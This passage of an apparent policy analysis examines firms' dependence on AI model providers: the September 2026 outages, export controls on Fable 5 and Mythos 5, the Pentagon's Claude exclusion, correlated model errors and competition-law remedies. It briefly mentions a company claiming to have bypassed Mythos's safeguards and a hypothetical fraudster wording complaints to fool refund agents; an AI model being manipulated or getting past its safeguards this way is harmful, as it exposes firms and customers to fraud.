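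Capacity limits reflect a shortage of computing power as well as pricing policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports that when Anthropic rented a large data centre from SpaceX in May, it said the extra computing power would let it raise usage limits. The July limit on Fable 5 applied to subscribers, who had to buy credits to use the model after 7 July, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

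### Three providers down on the same morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude began returning errors at about 13:23 UTC and Grok failed at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT and Codex followed at 14:43. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed its first fault in 34 minutes and that Claude recovered by 16:16. Claude's API failed along with its website, so the outage also stopped agents that companies had built on the API. Users in the United States filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT, according to Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026).

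The Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause, though the providers have not identified one. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of an estimated 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*). Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that it is unclear which partners the company meant. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier.

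ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports a different theory, that people who lost access to Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which doesn't support the theory. The worry about overload is still reasonable. Based on Menlo's market shares, if a fifth of Anthropic's demand moved to OpenAI at once, OpenAI's load would rise by roughly a third, and it might not have enough computers to serve it.

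A firm that used Claude with Grok as its backup might therefore have relied on one company's data centres for both. That company, SpaceX, could also withdraw the capacity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's statement that SpaceX reserves the right to reclaim it if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The programmer Simon Willison calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

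An earlier outage did have a confirmed common cause. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude for about three hours.

### What a second provider is worth

If the refund agent's provider is down 0.5% of the time, the agent is unavailable for about 3.65 hours in a 730-hour month. If the firm adds a second provider that is down equally often, and the two fail independently, both are down 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about a minute a month.

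Now suppose that 0.1 percentage points of each provider's downtime come from a cloud they share. Both are then down at the same time for at least 0.1% of the month, or about 44 minutes. The shared cloud causes only a fifth of each provider's downtime, but it makes their joint downtime about 40 times as long as it would be if their outages were independent. A firm choosing a backup should therefore ask where each model runs, because a backup on a different cloud may be worth more than a slightly better model on the same one.

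Switching to the backup also takes time. Suppose the other 175 minutes of the main provider's downtime come in three outages of about an hour, and the firm needs ten minutes each time to notice the fault and redirect the agent. It then loses 30 minutes to switching and 44 to failures of the shared cloud, so its total downtime falls from 219 minutes to 74.

All of this assumes that the firm has already tested its prompts on the second model. An untested backup helps only in a long interruption, because the main provider will usually recover from a shorter one before the backup is ready.

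A survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value suggests that few firms have planned their backup providers. It found that 73% of executives worked with at least two AI vendors. Among the reasons for this, scattered decisions within the organisation ranked first, and deliberately using several vendors to reduce risk ranked last. Only 9% of executives said they had an excellent understanding of their AI dependencies.

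### When a government orders the model off

The Fable 5 suspension lasted much longer than any of these outages. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched the model, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An official told Axios that the government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards.

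American customers lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

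The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The government had let some approved organisations use Mythos 5 again a few days earlier, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Renting models through a cloud provider can save a firm a security review, but customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer while Anthropic reconnected those services.

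RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that the restored Fable 5 would now pass some routine work, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8. A firm would therefore have had to rerun its tests before relying on the model again.

The damage was probably small because few firms could have built much on a model as new as Fable 5, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and technology companies. Fortune (2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos. An order against a model that thousands of firms had used for a year would do far more harm.

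Foreign customers are more exposed than American ones. The European Commission had only recently gained access when the order arrived, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the newspaper that export control was poorly suited to the purpose because it kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence just when they were supposed to. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to check how deeply they have built particular models into their systems and whether they may need to verify users' nationality.

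Providers also set their own national restrictions. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in unsupported countries such as China to companies anywhere that are more than half controlled by owners from those countries. If a Chinese company bought a firm in Singapore, the firm could therefore lose access to Anthropic's models.

### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

A government can also order its own staff and suppliers to stop using a model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, gives the dates. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,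 on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

MeriTalk reported in April that defence contractors had to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. A contractor that kept Claude for its other customers would have had to maintain two models. The deadline was also tight, since most executives in IBM's survey expected switching vendors for their core AI systems to take at least that long.

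The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work that the Pentagon considered covered by its contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Whether or not that fear was justified, any firm that rents a model runs the same risk, because the provider can change the model after the firm has come to depend on it.

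On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, given how it has treated similar rulings since 2018. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was illegal.

### How often firms are disrupted

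In IBM's survey, executives reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in the past two years. Interruptions and retirements by vendors were the leading cause, ahead of technical failures and models that had become less accurate. The disruptions also included problems inside the firms, such as a lack of skills, so not all of them were provider failures. Price increases ranked first in a separate list of unexpected changes.

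In a survey IBM ran with Oxford Economics, 81% of executives said a seven-day outage at their main AI vendor would have a severe or critical impact. IBM's claim that such an outage would effectively halt business operations goes further than their answers. The survey measures what executives expect, and few of them can have gone a week without their main vendor. IBM also has products to sell, and its claim that firms with the most control over their AI protect 55% more operating profit is based on estimated savings from avoided downtime.

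How severe a week's outage would be for the 1,000-person firm depends on how many of its ten support staff it has kept. The agent handles 5,000 complaints a month, so about 1,170 would arrive in a week. Each employee can handle 500 a month, or about 120 a week. If the firm has kept only one, about 1,050 customers would be waiting when the agent returned. If it has kept all ten, nobody would wait much longer than usual. Cutting staff therefore increased the firm's exposure to an outage.

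### When many firms make the same mistake

A provider can also harm many customers at once while its service is running normally. Suppose 1,000 firms let agents approve refunds, and a fraudster finds wording that has a 1% chance of fooling any given model. If each firm used a different model and the models failed independently, about ten firms would pay the fraudster. If all the firms used the same model in the same way, there would be a 1% chance that all 1,000 would pay and a 99% chance that none would. The expected loss is the same, but with a shared model any losses would hit every firm at once, perhaps before anyone had noticed the trick.

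Using different providers helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve.

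This matters to a firm that uses a second model to check the first. Suppose each complaint has four possible outcomes, and each model gets 500 of 10,000 complaints wrong. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on about 25 complaints and agree on the wrong outcome in about eight. But if some complaints are hard for every model, both might be wrong on 200. If they agree in 60% of those, the check misses 120 errors. The 200 is an assumption, and the benchmark questions were not refund complaints, but the firm could measure its own figure by running both models on complaints whose correct outcome it already knows.

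Shared models can cause harm even if they are more accurate than what they replace. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that firms ranking job applicants may each do better by adopting a more accurate algorithm, yet their hires can be worse overall because they all use the same one. An applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects is then less likely to be accepted by the next.

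### What financial regulators fear

Financial regulators worry about both problems because banks hold similar assets and owe each other money. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, listed dependence on a few outside suppliers first among AI's potential dangers. It also warned that widespread use of the same models and data could make markets move together. If many trading agents interpret bad news the same way, they will try to sell at the same time, and prices will fall further than the news justifies.

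The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). One was disruption at a supplier that banks could not quickly replace. Another was that common weaknesses in widely used models might lead many banks to misjudge the same risk and lend too cheaply. The Bank's 2024 survey of British financial firms, run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022. This share is based on mentions, not spending, so it is weak evidence of how much any bank relies on each provider.

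Both bodies described what could happen. The outages of September 2026 mildly tested the first fear, since three large providers failed together on a weekday morning and recovered within hours. The second fear is harder to test, because a shared misjudgement about loans might not show until borrowers stopped paying.

### One strong provider or many weak connectors

A firm would not necessarily be safer with a separate connector for every pair of applications. A large model provider can afford security staff and spare equipment that a small connector company can't, and the Drift attackers got in through a connector.

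Suppose the firm has 20 processes that each run through their own connector, and each connector is down 1% of the time, or 7.3 hours a month. An agent that replaces all the connectors is down 0.5% of the time, or 3.65 hours a month. Suppose also that the firm's staff can cover up to two processes by hand. If the connectors fail independently, more than two processes are down at once for only about three quarters of an hour a month. With the agent, all 20 are down together for 3.65 hours a month, so the firm as a whole is worse off even though each process is down for less time.

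Real connectors are less independent than in the example. Many firms run them through one hub such as Zapier, and one stolen set of Drift tokens exposed hundreds of companies. Having many connectors therefore helps less, and it doesn't help at all if they all depend on the same hub.

The firm can get most of the benefit of both arrangements by leaving routine transfers to converters and using the model only for tasks that need judgement. Then only refund decisions have to wait during an outage, and staff can handle the urgent ones by hand.

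However, a provider's good management does not protect against a government order. Fable 5 was working normally on 12 June, and governments are more likely to intervene with the most capable models, which the strongest providers make. An older model from the same provider would have been an adequate backup that month, except for Pentagon contractors, who had to stop using every Claude model for defence work. The safest backup against withdrawal is an open-weight model on the firm's own computers, because no provider can switch it off remotely. It may make more mistakes than the firm's usual model, so the firm should test it in advance and decide which refunds it may handle on its own.

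## What competition law and regulation can do

A firm can prepare for an outage by testing a backup model, but it needs legislators, regulators or courts to force a software vendor to give the firm's agent access or a model provider to hand over stored memory. So far they have done more to open phones and applications to AI agents than to open up the models behind the agents.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Nearest existing law |
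|---|---|---|
| A right for users' agents to reach applications | Vendors' blocks and restricted interfaces | EU decisions on Android and WhatsApp |
| Portability of prompts, memory and histories | Ties to one model provider | EU Data Act, though lawyers still debate whether it covers models |
| Bans on self-preference | Bundled agents with better access; steered purchases | EU Digital Markets Act; American remedies against Google |
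| Review of mergers and cloud partnerships | Concentration among model providers | General merger law |
| Limits on fees | Charges for using an outside agent or for leaving | EU Data Act; the WhatsApp order |
| Purchasing rules that require an exit plan | Customers who aren't ready to switch | EU rules for financial firms; American federal guidance |

### Which companies the rules reach

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets fixed rules for "gatekeepers", companies that run very large platforms. The European Commission presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual European turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company dominates a market or has harmed anyone. But the service must be in a category the Act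 lists, such as search engines, operating systems or virtual assistants.

In April 2026 the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counted seven gatekeepers with 23 listed services. None of the services was a virtual assistant, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a gatekeeper. The Commission decided that the Digital Markets Act needed no amendment and said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. The Act defines virtual assistants as software that processes requests and gives access to other services, a definition that fits AI agents well. Until the Commission designates an AI service, the Act reaches AI mainly where a gatekeeper builds it into a listed service, as Google does with Gemini on Android.

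On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which is separate from the Digital Markets Act (DMA). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI must now assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function, pay for independent audits and publish reports. The designation does not require OpenAI to let rivals connect or to help users leave. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the DMA's threshold, so size alone would not keep it out of the DMA.

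User numbers are a less useful measure for business agents, because a provider's API could run refund agents for thousands of firms without the provider having many users of its own. The Commission might bring such models under the DMA through cloud computing, which the act lists as a core platform service. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers.

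Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose similar rules on companies it finds to have "strategic market status". It gave Google that status in general search in October 2025. The decision covered the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant.

### Why market shares fit agents badly

Ordinary competition law restricts what a single company may do mainly if it is dominant (in Europe) or has monopoly power (in the United States). Courts usually start with the company's market share, which depends heavily on what they count. Anthropic has more than half of the model market by API spending, but fewer than half of the businesses in Ramp's data pay it.

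Defining the market is harder still. Regulators often ask whether customers would leave if a supplier raised its price by 5 to 10%. A 10% rise would cost the firm with the refund agent $12,000 a year, and leaving would cost $40,000, so the firm would probably stay for at least three years. A firm that had not yet chosen a provider would buy from a rival. A regulator who asked existing customers might therefore define a market containing only that provider, even though new customers could choose among several.

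Regulators can define a market around customers who are already locked in. When the European Commission opened a case against SAP in September 2025, it looked at maintenance and support for SAP's own software, a market in which SAP's share is bound to be high. Nobody has shown that a model provider has similar power over its existing customers, who can leave much more easily than SAP's can.

An agent can also have power over a seller without a large share of any market. The share in Agranat and Gal's example is 25% of a retailer's customers, and courts seldom find a company dominant with a share that low.

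Market shares can also change faster than courts decide cases. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, because the government had to prove a current monopoly and TikTok and YouTube had become Meta's competitors. Shares of the model market, such as Google's, have changed in less time than that case took.

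### A right to send an agent

Americans have no general right to use an agent with any service they choose. The ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity concerned computer-access law and left contracts in force. Since *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), American courts have rarely required companies to deal with their rivals.

The EU has gone further for phones. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), Google must give developers free access to Android features that its own services use. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 of these features that matter for AI. The Commission announced its binding decision on 16 July 2026 in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*. Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice and have it book a taxi in another app.

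Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, sorts the features into four groups: starting the assistant, giving it information, letting it act and supplying it with computing resources. A rival that lacks any of these would struggle against Gemini. One feature is screen automation, so Google must support the screen control that agents use when an API is missing. But the decision binds only Google, so a payroll vendor can still forbid automated use in its contract.

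To limit the security risks, the Commission let Google require a certificate before an assistant may use five of the features, including screen automation. Wolters Kluwer criticises this because Google will run the certification, or choose who runs it, and may suspend a rival it believes is harming users. One criterion is that the assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is hard for an outsider to measure. In an earlier decision, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who benefits from access.

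The safeguards will also take time to come into effect. The Commission expects users to notice the changes from July 2027. Wolters Kluwer gives Google's deadline as August 2027 for most features and August 2028 for voice activation.

The WhatsApp case rests on ordinary competition law. On 15 October 2025 Meta, its owner, banned rival general-purpose AI assistants from the interface through which businesses use WhatsApp, leaving only Meta AI. In March 2026 Meta let them back in for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports that the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published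 by EU Commission* adds that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion.

The investigation continues, and Meta said it would appeal. The order helps companies that offer AI assistants to consumers, not the group in the payroll example, because it gives no firm a right to connect its agent to SAP or Workday.

### Taking prompts and memory to another provider

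The EU's Data Act gives customers of "data processing services" a right to switch providers. *The New Switching Regime*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says the rules have applied since 12 September 2025 and cover software sold by subscription as well as rented computing. Customers can take their exportable data and digital assets with them, according to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*. The law firm Loyens & Loeff says the notice period for starting a switch can't exceed two months.

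Payroll vendors therefore fall within the Act, but its coverage of AI models is less certain. Oxford Law Blogs argues that the Act covers model APIs sold to businesses because the customer is in substance buying computing. The case for coverage is even clearer for models hosted by Microsoft or Amazon, since the Act already covers cloud services.

Even if courts accept this, the Act would do much more to help the 1,000-person firm leave its payroll vendor than its model provider. In the earlier examples, a guaranteed export saves $40,000 on the payroll move, while stored memory accounts for only $4,000 of the cost of changing models. Most of the remaining cost of changing models comes from adapting what the firm already has, which a right to export can't reduce.

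The law leaves other obstacles to switching in place. Loyens & Loeff notes that providers may withhold data about the internal functioning of their services where disclosure would expose trade secrets, and a provider would probably say this covers a fine-tuned model. Under the Act's recitals, penalties for ending a contract early are not switching charges, so a firm that switches may still lose money it has committed to spend. A draft amendment that EU governments were considering in April 2026 would exempt many older contracts for heavily customised software from most of the switching rules.

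Portability would help most with chat assistants, whose memories of an employee's work may exist nowhere else. But it could let a thief who got into an account export years of conversations in one file, and it would probably shrink introductory discounts, as in the two-period example.

### Stopping companies from favouring their own agents

A ban on self-preference stops a platform owner from treating its own products better than those of its rivals. The Android decision applies this idea to assistants, and a second decision applies it to data. From January 2027 Google must share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search, at a price based on a formula set by the European Commission.

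In September 2025, after Google lost the US case over its search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, the Chrome browser or the Gemini app. The ruling was meant to stop Google from using the same kind of deal to win the market for AI assistants.

Such bans cover only the companies that regulators have identified as powerful in older markets. Google must treat rival assistants on Android fairly, but OpenAI doesn't have the same duty towards shops that want ChatGPT to recommend them. SAP is not a gatekeeper, so the DMA doesn't stop it from giving its own assistant, Joule, better access than outside agents.

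The ban would also be difficult to enforce if it covered an agent's advice. A regulator can find payments for placement by checking a company's accounts, but it would have trouble proving why a model chose one payroll vendor over another. Bias can arise without any payment to the agent, as in Affonso's simulation. A ban on favouritism might therefore need tests of what agents recommend, which would add costs for small providers as well as large ones.

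### Mergers and cloud partnerships

Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the market's Herfindahl–Hirschman index by more than 100, to a level above 1,800. Using Menlo's market shares for 2026, a merger between OpenAI and Google's model business would raise the index by 2 × 31 × 9 = 558, when it is already above 4,000. Regulators would have a strong case for blocking the merger.

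The index is less useful for mergers between layers. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor combined a model maker with a large buyer of models, which would barely change the index. Yet the purchase led OpenAI to stop supplying Cursor. A regulator would have to predict such a reaction and weigh it against benefits such as avoiding two mark-ups on one product.

Partnerships are harder to review than acquisitions because the investor doesn't buy the whole company. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff described deals in which cloud companies invested in model providers that then had to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for the providers to switch clouds.

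Strict review of investments by larger companies could also protect the leading model providers. Anthropic and OpenAI relied partly on money and computing power from larger companies for their early growth. A newcomer that could not make such deals would find it harder to catch up. Regulators could instead allow the investments but forbid exclusive terms.

Cooperation among rivals can also break competition law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

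### Limits on fees

The WhatsApp order sets the price of access at zero. Meta complained that the order would give "some of the largest companies in the world" a paid product free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta is right that free access for some users can shift costs to others. Suppose a messaging service spends $1 million a month to carry 100 million business messages, 20 million of them from AI assistants. If every business paid equally per message, the price would be 1 cent. If AI assistants paid nothing, the other businesses would have to pay 1.25 cents per message to cover the cost.

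But a fee can also work as a ban. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called Meta's fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", according to Chan. A price based on cost would avoid both problems if regulators could measure the cost. The Commission chose a similar approach for search data, and it could do the same for WhatsApp in its final decision.

The Data Act limits what business software providers can charge customers for switching to another provider, but not what they can charge for agents' use of the software. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial technology, notes that switching charges end on 12 January 2027. ServiceNow could still charge for each action by an outside agent. If those charges were capped, it might raise its subscription price, and firms that don't use agents would then pay more. Limits on model providers' fees would run into a similar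 problem. Athey and Scott Morton describe how a provider whose usage fee is capped adds an access fee.

### Purchasing rules that require an exit plan

Before signing a contract, governments can require a supplier to show how they could switch to another one. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, for example with contract terms on the portability of data and models. The Pentagon later ordered the removal of Claude within 180 days, which showed that agencies need exit plans for reasons other than price.

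The EU has a comparable rule for private companies in finance. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have exit strategies for suppliers of critical computer services. A-Team Insight expects this Act and the Data Act to shift attention from what a contract promises to whether a firm can actually leave its supplier.

An exit plan is useful only if someone has tested it. Testing one for the refund agent would mean adapting the prompts for a second model and running the tests on it, at a cost of about $14,000. That is 12% of a $120,000 contract but 70% of a $20,000 one. A rule that applied to every contract would favour large suppliers, which can spread the cost over many customers. Governments could avoid this by asking for a full test only in large or critical contracts.

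Unlike the other remedies, this one affects the model layer directly without a court having to define a market or a regulator having to designate a company. It also gives providers a commercial reason to make switching easier, because they would otherwise lose government business. But it protects only the buyers who follow it.

### Opening one layer but not the other

Most current and forthcoming access rules weaken the companies that own applications and phones. The main beneficiaries include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents need access to those products. The rules may therefore speed up the shift of market power to model providers. In the earlier Shapley calculation, making only the applications replaceable helped the model provider as much as the customer. The customer kept more than half of the gain only when models became replaceable too. The calculation exaggerates the danger because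 it assumes a single model provider, while firms can already choose among several. It would become more accurate if one provider pulled ahead or if prompts and memories became harder to move.

Opening phones and messaging services also increases competition among model providers. A small company with a good assistant can reach users through WhatsApp or Android without paying to be preinstalled on every phone. The danger of lock-in to a model is therefore greater in business software, where opening a payroll application does not help a firm replace the model that runs its agent.

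#### When companies that build on models compete harder

Regulators could also try to make the companies that build products on a model compete harder with each other. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) examines how this would affect the provider, the companies and their customers. In its economic model, one provider sells to two competing firms. The paper's example is Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both fine-tuned OpenAI's models to make legal assistants.

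The provider first sets a price for each unit of fine-tuning data and another for each use of the finished model. Each firm then decides how much of its own data to clean and use for fine-tuning. More data makes a better product, but preparing it costs the firm more and more, and processing it costs the provider more and more. After seeing each other's quality, the firms set their prices, and customers buy. Demand for the first firm's product is

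d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θₚ(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂)

where p is price, q is quality, θₚ is the strength of price competition and θ_q the strength of quality competition. If θₚ is 2 and the first firm cuts its price by 0.1, its demand rises by 0.3, and 0.2 of that comes from its rival. A rule that makes prices easier to compare raises θₚ. A ban on exaggerated claims about what an AI product can do raises θ_q.

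Stronger price competition between the firms can leave the provider worse off. The firms take a smaller mark-up and sell more, which helps the provider, but thinner margins also give them less reason to pay for quality. Suppose the provider earns $1 on each question that lawyers ask and $100 on each batch of fine-tuning data, after its computing costs. Price cuts would bring in 5,000 more questions a month, worth $5,000. But the firms also buy 20 fewer batches, which costs the provider $2,000, and their worse products lose 4,000 questions, which costs it another $4,000. The provider ends up $1,000 worse off.

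In the model, stronger price competition between the firms lowers the provider's profit only if quality competition is strong enough. The provider then charges more for fine-tuning, so it loses more when the firms cut back on it. If quality competition is weak, stronger price competition raises the provider's profit.

Stronger quality competition always raises the provider's profit. Both firms buy more fine-tuning to keep up with each other, the provider charges more for it, and people use the improved products more. The firms always earn less because they pay for the extra fine-tuning.

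| Policy | Customers | Firms that build on the model | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger price competition | Gain if computing and data preparation are expensive, lose if they are cheap | May gain or lose | Loses if quality competition is strong, otherwise gains |
| Stronger quality competition | Always gain | Always lose | Always gains |
| Subsidised computing | Gain, but by more than the subsidy costs only if computing and data preparation are cheap | Lose if computing is expensive | Always gains |

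Price competition can leave customers worse off because the loss in quality may outweigh the lower price. This is more likely when fine-tuning is cheap, since firms then do a lot of it and have more to cut. A policy that promotes price competition could therefore start to harm customers as computing gets cheaper. One policy passage in the paper reverses the advice for cheap and expensive computing, but the formal results and the abstract support the version in the table.

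These results depend heavily on fine-tuning. If the firms did none, price competition would not reduce quality, and the provider would gain from that competition as usual. PayPal has already decided to fine-tune less. Qian and colleagues also assume a single provider, so a firm that dislikes its prices cannot switch to another. Still, two of the three policies always make the provider richer, which is a reason not to judge a policy by customers' gains alone.

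### Acting early or waiting

The argument for acting early is that competition law is slow and lost competitors rarely come back. Ribera (2026) said that keeping AI markets open to challengers was essential for innovation and customers' choice. The Commission's order that Meta restore access to WhatsApp was an emergency measure, yet it came nearly eight months after the ban. A small company that depended on WhatsApp might have closed before a final ruling.

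The think tank Bruegel (2026) supported the draft Android measures. It argued that they would prevent a monopoly in AI services and avoid a long and ineffective antitrust case if the Commission finalised and enforced them as drafted. The Commission then added the certification scheme, so Bruegel's prediction now depends partly on how Google treats its competitors.

*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics, argues against early rules written specially for AI. It explains that the DMA's obligations mostly come from old cases against particular technology companies, and AI markets may not develop in the same way. A social network improves when more people join, but a model's users gain little directly from each other. Useful data is also becoming easier to get. The white paper argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have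 grown so quickly if Google and Meta could have carried their power into AI.

ICLE prefers competition law, which is slower but can adapt to new facts, and warns that premature rules could discourage innovation. But it accepts that large companies still control cloud computing and access to users.

The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that the older companies have not taken over AI, but weaker evidence that the model market will stay open, because Menlo estimates that the two companies now receive 86% of API spending. ICLE's point about network effects is more persuasive, since it helps explain how Google could lose so much of its share in a year. But model providers have other advantages of size, such as spreading training costs over more customers.

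The two sides disagree less about phones and messaging, where Google and Meta already have power and a temporary order is easy to reverse. Meta, for example, can start charging again if it wins its case. Rules for model providers are riskier because a regulator might write them around the way agents store memory today, and providers would then have to keep that design after a better one appeared.

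Early rules can also be slow to take effect. The Commission designated Android under the DMA in September 2023, but most of the AI features that Google has to share will not reach users until the summer of 2027. If the Commission designated an AI assistant as a gatekeeper's service, its owner would have six months to comply, and disputes about what compliance requires could take another year or more.
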